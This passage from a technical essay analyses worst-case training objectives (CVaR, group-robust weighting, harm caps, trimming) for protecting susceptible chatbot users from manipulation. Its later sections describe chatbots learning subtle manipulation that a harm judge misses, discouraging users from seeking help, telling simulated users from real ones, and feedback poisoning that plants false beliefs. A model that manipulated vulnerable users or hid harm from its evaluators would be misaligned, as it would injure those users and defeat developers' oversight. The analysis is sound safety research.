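Suppose two groups have equal weights and harms of 0.3 and 0.1, and the step size is 1. The multipliers are 1.35 and 1.11, so the weights move to about 0.55 and 0.45. If the harms stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would reach 0.88 and 0.12. If training then reduced the first group's harm to 0.1, the weights would stop changing but stay unequal, because they reflect each group's accumulated harm over all of training. If nothing could reduce the first group's harm, that group would eventually take nearly all the weight, and the second group would have almost no influence on the policy.

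Small groups can cause very large weight updates unless the step size is small. In the version that Ramesh and colleagues use, each step draws one example, more often from larger groups, and multiplies its loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. For a 2% group, that factor is 50. At a step size of 1, one example with a harm of 0.5 would multiply the group's weight by exp(25), or about 70 billion. At a step size of 0.01, it would multiply the weight by only 1.28.

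Ramesh and colleagues prove that the gap between this procedure's worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes a convex loss, and they show that the loss is convex when a developer trains only the last layer of a language model. The result applies to the model's parameters averaged over all rounds. Neither condition usually holds in practice, because developers train many layers and release the final version.

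### Caps on harm

A developer can also leave measured reward as the thing to maximise and limit how much harm any user or group may suffer. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard form of this problem, which maximises reward while keeping each of several costs under its own limit. Each group's mean harm can be one of those costs. A common way to solve it gives each cap its own version of the multiplier λ that *Safe RLHF* applies to average cost:

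1. Choose a cap *d* and set a multiplier λ_g to zero for each user or group.
2. Run conversations and estimate each mean harm *H*_g.
3. Replace each λ_g with λ_g + *s* · (*H*_g − *d*), or with zero if the result is negative. The multiplier grows while the harm is above the cap and shrinks while it is below.
4. Update the policy to maximise average reward minus the sum of λ_g · *H*_g.
5. Repeat.

The earlier detector flagged 67 of the 1,000 users in Case B, including 18 of the 20 who are susceptible. If the cap on the flagged group's mean harm and the step size are both 0.01, the group's multiplier, λ, grows by 0.00124 per round while the chatbot manipulates all its victims, because the group's mean harm is then 0.134. Manipulating one flagged user adds 0.3/1,000 to average reward but incurs a penalty of λ × 0.5/67. The penalty exceeds the gain once λ passes 0.0402, which takes 33 rounds.

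If the policy then stopped manipulating at once, the flagged group's harm would be zero and the multiplier would shrink by 0.0001 per round. Nine rounds later it would be below 0.0402, and manipulation would again improve the training objective. Averaged over a long training run, harm would settle near the cap, even though some versions of the chatbot would far exceed it. Real policies change more gradually, which should soften these swings, but a developer still has to check the version they release.

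The example also shows that this procedure learns by exceeding the cap. Flagged users receive manipulative replies for 33 rounds so that their multiplier can grow. Those replies would harm real users.

The form of the cap also matters. Gu and colleagues list a probabilistic version, which requires total cost to stay under a limit with at least a given probability. Such a rule might allow at most 2% of users to suffer a harm above 0.1. In Case B, the chatbot would still satisfy this rule if it manipulated all 20 susceptible users, however much it harmed each of them. A cap on CVaR at 2% would prevent this.

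*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* shows how to enforce a CVaR cap with a single multiplier. Training adjusts the threshold, the policy and the multiplier together, combining the CVaR procedure's learned threshold with the growing penalty used here. The paper defines α as a confidence level, so protecting the worst 2% means setting α to 98%. A single multiplier is more practical than separate caps for each user, because each new user's multiplier would start at zero and protect them only after the chatbot had harmed them.

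Two details of the method also matter for chatbots. In its derivation, the paper adds the total cost so far to the policy's input, because the best next action can depend on how much of the cap is already used up. A chatbot that limits dependence over several months would need some record of how dependent the user has already become. The method also assumes that at least one policy keeps the cost strictly below the cap. If harm is measured relative to an honest policy, that policy meets the assumption for any positive cap, because its harm is zero by definition. If harm is measured relative to not using the chatbot, a per-user cap of 0.01 is impossible to meet for the user who loses 0.5 in sleep from any version, so her multiplier would keep growing throughout training.

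### Batches that contain no susceptible users

All three procedures rely on samples, and susceptible users are rare. If they make up 2% of a large service's users, a random batch of 64 users has a 27% chance (0.98⁶⁴) of containing none and a 36% chance of containing exactly one. A developer would need batches of 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one, and 228 for a 99% chance.

Because susceptible users are scarce, CVaR updates are very uneven. Each user above the threshold gets a weight of 50, so a batch with one susceptible user produces 0.78 times the average pressure against manipulation, and a batch with three produces 2.34 times the average. More than a quarter of batches produce none.

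Ranking users within each batch makes this worse, because the worst-ranked user gets extra weight even when the batch contains nobody from the true tail. In Case B, it would also underestimate the harm. The worst 2% of a batch of 64 is 1.28 users, so the batch estimate counts the worst user fully and the next at 28%. This estimate averages about 0.32 over many batches, while the true CVaR is 0.5. A threshold carried over between batches mostly avoids this problem, since a batch without susceptible users then adds no weight to anyone.

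More conversations per user can't make up for too few users. Liu and colleagues bound the error of their updates by a term proportional to 1/(*BN*) + 1/*B*, where *B* is the number of prompts in a batch and *N* is the number of responses to each. Increasing *N* shrinks only the first part. If *B* counts users and *N* counts conversations per user, the same reasoning suggests that 64 users with 100 conversations each still give a poor estimate of a 2% tail.

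### Oversampling

A developer who has some idea of which users are susceptible can sample them more often. Suppose half of each batch comes from the 67 users the detector flagged and half from everyone else. A batch of 64 then contains about 8.7 susceptible users on average instead of 1.28, and almost always contains at least one.

To keep the objective the same, training must give the oversampled users proportionally less weight. Flagged users are 6.7% of the population and 50% of the batch, so each gets a weight of 0.067/0.5 = 0.134. Each of the others gets 0.933/0.5 = 1.866. The threshold update needs the same correction. CVaR multiplies the weight of users above the threshold by 50, so a flagged user above it gets a weight of 6.7 instead of 50, which makes the updates much steadier.

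With this correction, the detector's mistakes do less damage than in a group-robust objective. The two susceptible users it missed appear in about one batch in fifteen, and each has a weight of 93 when they appear and exceed the threshold. The signal from them is noisy, but they still count fully in the objective. Separate caps for flagged and unflagged users would leave them unprotected.

### Simulated susceptible users

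Simulated users solve the scarcity problem more directly. A developer can write as many as needed, as Williams and colleagues did for therapy-talk, or start from profiles like the 30 in SIM-VAIL. Each simulated user can talk to both the current policy and the honest baseline, so the developer can compare the results to measure the policy's effect on that individual, which nobody can observe in a real person. Training on simulated users also avoids harming real people while a multiplier grows.

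However, the protection may not carry over to real people, for example if reward comes from real users and harm estimates come from simulated ones. Training then rewards the policy for manipulating real users but penalises it for manipulating simulated ones, which favours a policy that can tell them apart. Williams and colleagues found that a model could target users based only on a favourite colour, and a simulated user's writing style is probably at least as easy to recognise. Taking simulated users' opening messages from real conversations should make them harder to distinguish from real users. Collecting both reward and harm estimates from each simulated user would also help, because the penalty would then apply to the same conversations that produce the reward.

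The developer also chooses what share of simulated users are susceptible. If half are, CVaR at α = 2% protects the worst 4% of the susceptible users, who may all have the most extreme profile. The developer has to either weight the profiles by how common they are in reality, which is hard to estimate, or choose α to suit the simulated mix.

Simulated users must also change in response to what the system does. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, give a striking example of what happens if they don't. Their recommender never shows harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions may look elsewhere and find one. The objective is the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm:

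*p*(click) − λ · (1 − *p*(click)) · *q*,

where *q* is the chance that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. If the user's tastes are fixed, *q* is a constant, and the expression always increases with *p*(click). The best policy is therefore the one that gets the most clicks, whatever the value of λ. The penalty has no effect at all.

Once recommendations can change tastes, *q* depends on what the recommender shows, and the penalty starts to matter. Chee and colleagues tested this in a simulation that started from real film ratings and used parental guidelines to classify films as harmful. Their policies did up to 77% better than the baselines at combining clicks with low harm. They measured average harm and had no worst-case objective, but the same problem would affect a worst-case objective. A chatbot can't learn to avoid creating dependence from a simulated user who never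 becomes more dependent, even if training gives that user more weight.

### Experiments up to 2024

Experiments with worst-case objectives have tested parts of these procedures, mostly in other settings. None of the experiments described here trained a model not to manipulate susceptible users, so their results mainly show whether the training methods work.

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* includes an advertising simulation in which a CVaR constraint protected the company, not its users. The constraint kept revenue above a yearly target in bad cases, which were the customers' series of visits that brought in the least revenue. The experiment did not address harm to users or their dissatisfaction.

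Sagawa and colleagues (2019) studied group DRO in image models, in a paper subtitled *On the Importance of Regularization for Worst-Case Generalization*. The worst case was taken over groups, and the loss penalised wrong predictions. A large neural network can fit nearly every training example, including those from the worst group. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so no group stands out as needing more weight, and the model may still do badly on new members of the worst group. To reduce this risk, regularisation limits how closely the model fits its training data. Any of these procedures could run into the same problem. For example, a chatbot trained on a few dozen simulated susceptible users could memorise how to treat them and fail with a real person who writes differently.

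*Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* (Singh et al., 2020) came closer to the concern with susceptible users because it measured harm. Chee and colleagues describe the paper's method as using reinforcement learning to balance a reward for engagement against a "health risk".

Two papers from 2024 applied group objectives to language models. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that one reward model trained on everyone's preferences learns an average of them. The paper tested this with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 71.6% for the first and 42%, worse than chance, for the second.

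The method trains a separate reward model for each group without knowing which annotators belong to which group. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats. With 60 training annotators from two groups, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The policy is then trained in rounds, each updating it only for the group with the lowest expected reward. This is a more extreme version of the exponential weighting, because the worst group gets all the weight at once.

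In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones.

The larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's answers beat the original model's according to each group's preferences. In one pair, the new method won 57.5% and 60% of comparisons for the two groups, while ordinary training on a 10:1 mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. Ordinary training on an even mix won 56% and 52%, and is the fairer comparison because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the clusters from an even mix of annotators. Across the three pairs, the new method's gain over the even-mix baseline was between 1 and 2 percentage points for one group and between 2 and 8 for the other. Most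 of these gains could be due to chance, because the evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points.

The tail in this work consisted of the most dissatisfied groups of users, so the method has the same weakness as other methods that cluster users by preference. When users in a cluster want their bad habits approved, reducing their dissatisfaction can mean approving those habits.

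Ramesh and colleagues work with known groups. Their method, GRPO, builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Their method is unrelated to the algorithm, also abbreviated GRPO, that Eshuijs and colleagues used.

They also prove that if the prompt includes the user's group, maximising the worst group's reward gives the same ideal policy as maximising the average, just as it does when a policy can respond to every user independently. Using the worst-case objective only when maximising reward therefore adds nothing, so they apply it earlier, when fitting the preference data, where a limited model has to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another.

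In simulations with 300 preference pairs, Ramesh and colleagues compared their robust method with ordinary training and with the simpler fix of weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size. Their method had the lowest worst-group loss and error when groups differed in both size and difficulty. Weighting by size can't help a group that is hard to learn for reasons other than its size. A developer who simply gives susceptible users more weight because they are rare therefore has no way of knowing whether the extra weight is enough.

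They then trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response to each question was the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Across five runs, the robust method reduced the model's loss on the worst-off country and raised its accuracy there. Training put more weight on two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly from the start. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data of the five. The worst case was again defined over groups, and the loss measured how poorly the model predicted their opinions. Ramesh and colleagues say the method offers little advantage when groups are of similar size and difficulty.

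### Experiments from 2026

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of CVaR training on a language model, though they defined the tail over responses. Their main model was Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards, but they also tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. A separate model scored the outputs on three tasks, rating answers for harmfulness, text for toxicity and film reviews for positivity.

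The table shows how much the training level, α, affects harmfulness scores, where higher is safer. The last row shows the single model that takes α as an input, which Liu and colleagues trained at five levels from 10% to 90%.

| Training | Mean score, worst 20% of responses | Mean score, worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method at α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
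| Chaudhary and colleagues' method at α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

With training at 90%, which is close to ordinary training, the worst fifth of responses scored far below the rest. Training at 10% improved them considerably and also did slightly better on the broader measure. On film reviews, however, training at 10% raised the score of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. These scores varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of around 0.25, that the 0.10 drop is weak evidence of a real decline.

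When Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each level, the learned threshold usually did better than ranking within batches. This is encouraging for the CVaR procedure over users, where ranking has the further problem that some batches contain no susceptible people. Liu and colleagues also had a different language model judge the answers, to check that the gains didn't depend on the scorer used in training, and the adjustable model remained close to the separately trained ones. But the lowest level they trained at was 10%, and a 2% tail would provide a fifth as many examples. Two of the tasks concerned harmful or toxic text, but the scorers didn't take the reader into account, so they would miss a reply that is harmless to most people and dangerous to someone three days sober.

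Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three kinds of robustness in one training loop for DPO. Each round has three stages:

1. Change the numerical representation of each prompt slightly, in the direction that increases the loss most.
2. Raise the weights of the groups with the highest loss on these altered prompts, using the exponential rule.
3. Update the model on the weighted loss.

The loss also allows for the possibility that some preference labels are wrong. The tail is therefore over groups, prompts and labels at once.

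They tested the method on preferences built from a dataset of emotional text, with six groups formed by clustering similar prompts and responses. When groups, prompts and preferences shifted together, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model had a worst-group accuracy of 76.4% with ordinary DPO, 76.1% with group weighting alone, 79.7% with altered prompts alone and 79.9% with the full method. Across both models and all five test conditions, group weighting alone changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO.

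Jian and Yang treat group weighting alone as equivalent to Ramesh and colleagues' method, so this result is discouraging for that method, though it comes from small models and one dataset. The experiment provides little evidence about harm, because the groups were clusters of text rather than kinds of people and the loss measured errors in judging preferences. It suggests that making a model reliable when users phrase things differently may protect the worst group more than reweighting does. For susceptible users, that would mean training on many different ways of revealing the same dependence or craving.

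Their method also limits how far the group weights can move from the groups' actual shares. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a group with a 2% share can receive at most 12% of the weight. To protect a small group, the developer has to set a high limit, even though large weights on few examples make training less stable. Jian and Yang's bound on the error in the trained parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples in the smallest group. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as many examples from that group, whose members are the hardest to find.

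## Noise, outliers and false reports in the worst case

A worst-case objective concentrates training on the users with the highest harm scores. Some of those scores are high because the chatbot harmed the user, but others are high because a judge model wrongly scored a conversation as harmful or someone reported harm that never happened. These errors mostly cancel out in an average, but they accumulate in the worst 2% of users because an error that raises a user's score also makes that user more likely to be in that group.

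### Noise that looks like harm

Take a chatbot that harms none of its 1,000 users, and suppose each harm score contains a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score will typically be within about 0.003 of zero, but the other measures give much larger figures:

| Measure | Effect of the errors | Expected score with no true harm |
|---|---|---|
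| Most harmed user | The largest of 1,000 errors is about 3.24 standard deviations | 0.32 |
| CVaR at 2% | The largest 20 errors average about 2.42 standard deviations | 0.24 |
| Worst of ten groups of 100 | Each group's error shrinks to 0.01, and the largest of ten is about 1.54 times that | 0.015 |

A developer who had capped CVaR at 0.01 would see 0.24 and conclude that the chatbot was failing. Because there is no harm to remove, the multiplier on the cap would keep growing until the penalty outweighed the reward. The easiest way to reduce the penalty might be to make replies so short and bland that the judge scores them all alike, which would lower the noise but make the chatbot less useful.

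Noise would also change which users CVaR training focuses on. Each round would multiply the weight of about 20 people by 50 and push the policy away from whatever it had said to them, although they are in the tail only by chance. New conversations would bring new errors and put a different 20 people in the tail. If the developer instead trains repeatedly on a stored set of scores, the errors stay the same, and a large model can learn to fit them.

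Noise also takes weight away from real victims. In Case B, the chatbot manipulates 20 users, and each suffers a harm of 0.5. About 19 of the 20 highest scores still belong to victims when the error is 0.1, but only about 6 do when it is 0.3, so about 70% of the extra weight then goes to people the chatbot never harmed.

Some users' scores are noisier than others', perhaps because they have had few conversations or write in a dialect that the judge handles poorly. If nobody is harmed, and 100 of the 1,000 users have an error of 0.3 while the rest have 0.1, about 18 of the 20 highest scores will come from those 100. The objective would then adapt the chatbot mainly to the users whose scores are least accurate.

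Repeated measurement is the most direct remedy. Averaging over *k* independent conversations divides the error by √*k*, so nine conversations per user would reduce an error of 0.3 to 0.1. In Case B, that raises the number of victims among the 20 highest scores from about 6 to about 19. Averaging doesn't help if the judge misreads the same person the same way every time.

Shrinkage, a standard statistical correction, moves each score towards the mean of the user's group:

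adjusted score = group mean + *B* × (user's score − group mean).

*B* is the variance of true harm divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If true harm doesn't vary, *B* is zero, everyone gets the group mean, and the false tail disappears. If it does vary, shrinkage changes who is in the tail only when some scores are noisier than others or users belong to different groups. Otherwise the users' order doesn't change, so the same 20 people stay in the tail.

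Shrinkage can also hide real harm. In Case B with an error of 0.1, *B* is about 0.33, and a victim who scores 0.5 gets an adjusted score of 0.17. The formula works well when harm varies smoothly across people, but badly when most people suffer none and a few suffer a lot. The developer is trying to find out how harm is distributed, but if they already knew that 2% of users suffer 0.5 and the rest nothing, they could do better. A score of 0.3 would then mean a 20% chance that the user is a victim, and a score of 0.4 would mean a 97% chance.

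A third remedy is to select the worst-scoring users with one set of conversations and measure their harm with another. If there is no true harm, the second measurement averages zero. In Case B with an error of 0.3, the 20 highest scores average about 0.79 at first, but the same people average about 0.15 when measured again, because 14 of them are not victims. The true CVaR is 0.5. The first figure tends to be too high and the second too low, so the developer can use them as a rough range.

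Noise therefore makes the tail look worse than it is, while averaging within groups makes it look milder, and the two biases need not cancel. Suppose the developer in Case B uses ten groups of 100, with two victims in each. Every group's true mean harm is 0.01. With an error of 0.1 per user, the worst group's measured mean will be about 0.025, more than half of which is noise, and nobody could tell from that figure that 20 people each lost 0.5. Smaller groups would dilute the harm less but increase the noise.

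### Trimming the highest scores

Worst-case training can go wrong even on data with no added errors. Zhai and colleagues showed this with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, where the loss measures wrong predictions, not harm. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases to minimise either the average loss, CVaR or the chi-square objective. Both robust objectives gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, on average and for the worst of four overlapping groups based on race and sex. Accuracy also jumped up and down during training while the training and test losses fell steadily, which suggests that the problem lay in the data rather than the optimiser.

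To test this, they trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated the process five times. On the remaining 4,049 cases, both robust objectives became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of these labels. The robust methods became unstable again and much less accurate, while ordinary training did slightly worse. They acknowledge that the removal step was crude. It may have discarded some correct but difficult cases along with the errors.

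Their remedy, DORO, adds a trimming step to each round of training:

1. Draw a batch and compute every example's loss.
2. Sort the losses and set aside the highest share ε, which the developer chooses.
3. Compute CVaR or the chi-square objective on the rest.
4. Update the model and draw a new batch.

An example that trimming sets aside in one round can count in the next. The theory holds only if ε is at least the true share of bad data, which the developer has to guess.

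Zhai and colleagues then tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger datasets. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task was to recognise blond hair. CivilComments contains 269,038 online comments, and the task was to recognise toxic ones. Each of the larger datasets had 16 overlapping groups. The table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
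|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in every comparison, though the confidence intervals with and without trimming overlap on CivilComments and, for chi-square, on CelebA. Trimming also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy from one pass through the data to the next was 11.5 points under CVaR, 4.0 under CVaR with trimming, and 0.7 under ordinary training.

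These gains depended on group labels. Zhai and colleagues trained without group labels but used them to pick the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy. When they picked versions by average accuracy, CVaR or trimmed CVaR instead, the worst-group accuracy of trimmed CVaR on CelebA dropped from 72.2% to between 39.8% and 45.4%. Ordinary training did better than every robust method under all three rules. A developer who can't identify susceptible users would also have to pick a model without group labels.

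*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* by Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) extends the approach to predicting how long patients survive, where one person's loss can depend on other people's data. A harm measure that ranked users against each other would create the same kind of dependence. In simulations with outliers, trimming stabilized training that was otherwise unstable.

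### When the outliers are the victims

In Case B, trimming the worst 2% of the 1,000 users removes exactly the 20 who need protection. The other 980 have a harm of zero, so CVaR is also zero and training doesn't penalize the manipulation. It wouldn't penalize more severe harm to the victims either, since that would only make them more certain to be trimmed.

A smaller trim does less damage. At ε = 0.5%, trimming removes five victims from the objective, and CVaR at 2% among the remaining 995 users is still about 0.38. But the chatbot could manipulate any five users without increasing the objective, or 5,000 in a service with a million users.

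Trimming within small batches has an uneven effect. With 64 users per batch and ε = 2%, trimming removes the worst-scoring user from each batch. If 2% of a large user base are victims and the scores are accurate, this removes about 57% of victims' appearances in batches. The rest are kept only because another victim in the same batch scored worse.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as the trimmed fraction, ε, increased. It was highest at 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues suspect is near the true rate of bad data. The smallest group, blond men, was not much larger, at about 0.8% of the data. Worst-group accuracy was also best when CVaR covered 20% to 25% of the data, many times the smallest group's share. A developer who wants to protect 2% of users may therefore get better results by training on a tail wider than 2%, although this extrapolates from photographs.

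Hashimoto and colleagues did not settle whether any method could protect unknown groups and also resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a method that does both, but they also prove that some error is unavoidable. We can restate the example in their proof as a choice between two chatbot policies. The first has harm scores of 0.5 for 2% of users and zero for everyone else. The second is overcautious and has a score of 0.25 for every user. If the high scores are real, CVaR at 2% is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.25 for the second, so the developer should choose the second. If they are errors, the first policy harms nobody and is better by 0.25. The data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm that uses only these scores can be sure of choosing correctly.

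### Telling a harmed user from a bad measurement

The developer therefore needs further evidence about high-scoring users. A second instrument helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of the 980 unharmed users in Case B, or about 20 people. If a second judge has the same error rate and its errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same user less than once on average. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, so a clinician who reads the conversation is a better second judge. A clinician can practically review 20 users, but a service with a million users would have 20,000 to review and would have to sample them.

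Developers can also check for judge errors by scoring a simulated user under both the current policy and the honest baseline, then subtracting one score from the other. If the judge misreads the user's style equally in both cases, the error cancels, and the difference still includes any harm caused by the policy.

It may also be possible to tell groups from isolated errors by looking for patterns among the high scores. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* that trimming methods assume, often wrongly, that outliers have higher losses than members of minority groups. They look instead at each example's gradient, the direction in which that example would change the model's parameters. Members of a badly served group should push the parameters in similar directions and form a cluster, while a mislabeled example usually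 stands alone.

In logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions, each example's gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the example's features. The gradients are therefore close to zero for examples the model predicts well, and spread out according to the features for examples it predicts badly. A clustering algorithm can then find dense groups and discard isolated points.

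Zeng and colleagues compared clustering by gradients with clustering by ordinary features on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with land or water backgrounds. They scored agreement with the true groups on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about chance. Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.75, and features scored at most 0.39. Adding outliers barely changed either result.

If a chatbot uses the same kind of flattery on many dependent users, their gradients might cluster in the same way. But the method would discard the data of a user whom the chatbot harmed in an unusual way, and coordinated false reports would form their own cluster.

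### False and strategic reports

Users can deliberately influence a worst-case objective by filing false reports. If one of 1,000 users of a harmless chatbot falsely reports a harm of 1, average harm rises by 0.001, CVaR at 2% (the average over the worst 20 users) rises by 0.05, and the maximum rises by 1. With a million users, the same report raises CVaR by only 1/20,000 but still raises the maximum by 1.

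A coordinated group can remove all of the victims' influence on the objective. In Case B, 20 accounts that each report a harm of 1 would fill the worst 2% and push out all 20 victims, whose harm is 0.5.

False reports don't have to be malicious. A user who wants permission to drink may sincerely report that honest advice hurt him, and a harm measure that relied on such reports would have the same flaw as measured reward.

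In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study people who misstate their preferences to influence training. They call a method strategyproof if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues' method of training for the least satisfied group, is not strategyproof, and neither is a method that maximises average welfare.

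Under a worst-case objective, users can benefit from exaggerating their preferences. Suppose a developer can set a chatbot's bluntness anywhere from 0 to 1, and one user wants 0 while another wants 0.6. Minimising the larger of their two disappointments gives 0.3. If the second user claims to want 1, the setting moves to 0.5, which is much closer to the 0.6 he wants.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic person can make the policy produced by the average-welfare method almost as bad as possible. In their construction, this person strongly disagrees with the others and exaggerates a preference about something nobody actually cares about. They don't prove an equally strong result for MaxMin-RLHF.

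Preventing all strategic reporting can also greatly reduce average welfare. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method trained on *k* people's preferences can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic theorem about voting, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce terrible results for most people.

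With some restrictions on the available policies, Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by estimating each person's preferences separately and taking the median of each component. Exaggeration has little effect on a median, and the remaining incentive to misreport shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. However, they designed the method for average welfare, and a median protects a minority poorly. In Case B, for example, the median of the 1,000 harm scores is zero.

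False feedback can also change what a model does for everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only send prompts and vote on the replies. After training on this feedback mixed with ordinary data, models with 7 billion parameters were more likely to accept invented facts and false financial news and to write insecure code, though their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers suggest this is because ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects, so adding more of it does little to cancel a consistent false signal.

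The effect was strong when the models chose between two answers, but outside coding it was far weaker when they answered freely. Hillel and colleagues also used ordinary preference training, which gives no example extra weight for being in the tail. A worst-case objective could amplify false feedback that entered its harm measure, although they did not test this.

The amplification appears directly in the mathematics of Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. In their model, a learner compares one sequence of actions per round with a fixed reference, and an adversary can flip up to *C* of the preference labels over *K* rounds. The learner tries to maximise CVaR. When *C* is above zero, its total shortfall from the best policy is bounded by a quantity that grows, up to logarithmic and smaller terms, as

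(*d*/κ) · √(*K*/α) + *dC*/(κα).

Here *d* is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ describes how strongly preferences respond to differences in reward. The first term is the ordinary learning error, and the second is the error due to flipped labels. Reducing α from 100% to 2% multiplies the first term by about seven and the second by 50. The second grows faster because a false label can mainly affect cases in the tail, each of which may carry 1/α times the normal weight.

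To limit the damage, Ni and Lai give less weight to unfamiliar kinds of comparison, where one label could change the reward estimate most. They set the weight before seeing the label, so unlike trimming, their method doesn't discount a report for being bad news. In a simulation with nine options, α = 20% and 20 flipped labels in 6,000 rounds, the total shortfall was about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for an equally cautious version without the weights.

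The method requires an upper limit on the number of false labels, and it defines the tail over sequences of actions rather than users. Susceptible users may also be the unfamiliar cases. If so, reducing the influence of unfamiliar comparisons would slow learning about the people who most need protection.

### Training that hides the harm

So far the errors have come from measurement or from users, but training can also produce them. It rewards any change that lowers measured harm, whether or not true harm falls. Suppose that in Case B the chatbot can treat each of the 20 susceptible users in one of three ways:

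| Behaviour | Extra reward | True harm | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open manipulation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtle manipulation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

With a penalty of *w* per unit of measured harm, open manipulation is most profitable when *w* is below about 0.2, subtle manipulation is most profitable from about 0.2 to 20, and honest advice is most profitable only above 20. A weight of 1 would be enough to prevent manipulation if the chatbot could only manipulate openly, but here it replaces open manipulation with subtle manipulation. Measured harm falls by 98%, but the victims are no better off. A cap of 0.01 on CVaR at 2% also allows subtle manipulation.

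Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot moved to a kind of harm that the judge let through. Worst-case training adds to the incentive to hide harm, because hiding the harm to one victim lowers CVaR at 2% by 50 times as much as it lowers the average.

The policy can also affect the evidence that reaches the judge. Besides avoiding revealing questions, a chatbot might persuade a user that a relapse was the right decision, or discourage her from talking to someone who would notice the damage. Training will reinforce any of these habits that improve the score, even without a plan to deceive the developer.

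Choosing the policy version with the lowest measured harm makes harm look smaller than it is, the opposite of the bias from selecting the worst users. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally harmful versions, measures the CVaR of each with an error of 0.05, and releases the one with the lowest figure. On average, that version will look about 0.13 less harmful than it is.

Making the judge stricter helps only with harm it can detect, and retraining it on cases it missed requires someone to find them first. Outcomes recorded outside the conversation, such as whether a user was still sober three months later, are harder for a policy to hide, but they are available too late and for too few people to guide most training updates.

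## What the protection costs other users

If a developer rejects the warmer chatbot of Case A, 980 users miss out on a total gain of 19.6 units and the 20 susceptible users avoid a total loss of 10. The other users therefore forgo 1.96 units of benefit for each unit of harm avoided. A developer who weights the susceptible users' losses more than 1.96 times as heavily as everyone else's gains will reject the change.

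A mixed objective can do this without anyone having to identify the susceptible users. Let *t* be the share of the objective that depends on the tail. The developer minimises

(1 − *t*) × average harm + *t* × CVaR at 2%.

The warmer behaviour has an average harm of −0.0096 and a CVaR of 0.5, while both are zero under the old behaviour. The old behaviour has the lower mixture score once *t*, the weight on CVaR, exceeds 0.0096/0.5096, or about 1.9%. A small weight on CVaR is therefore enough to protect the 20 users.

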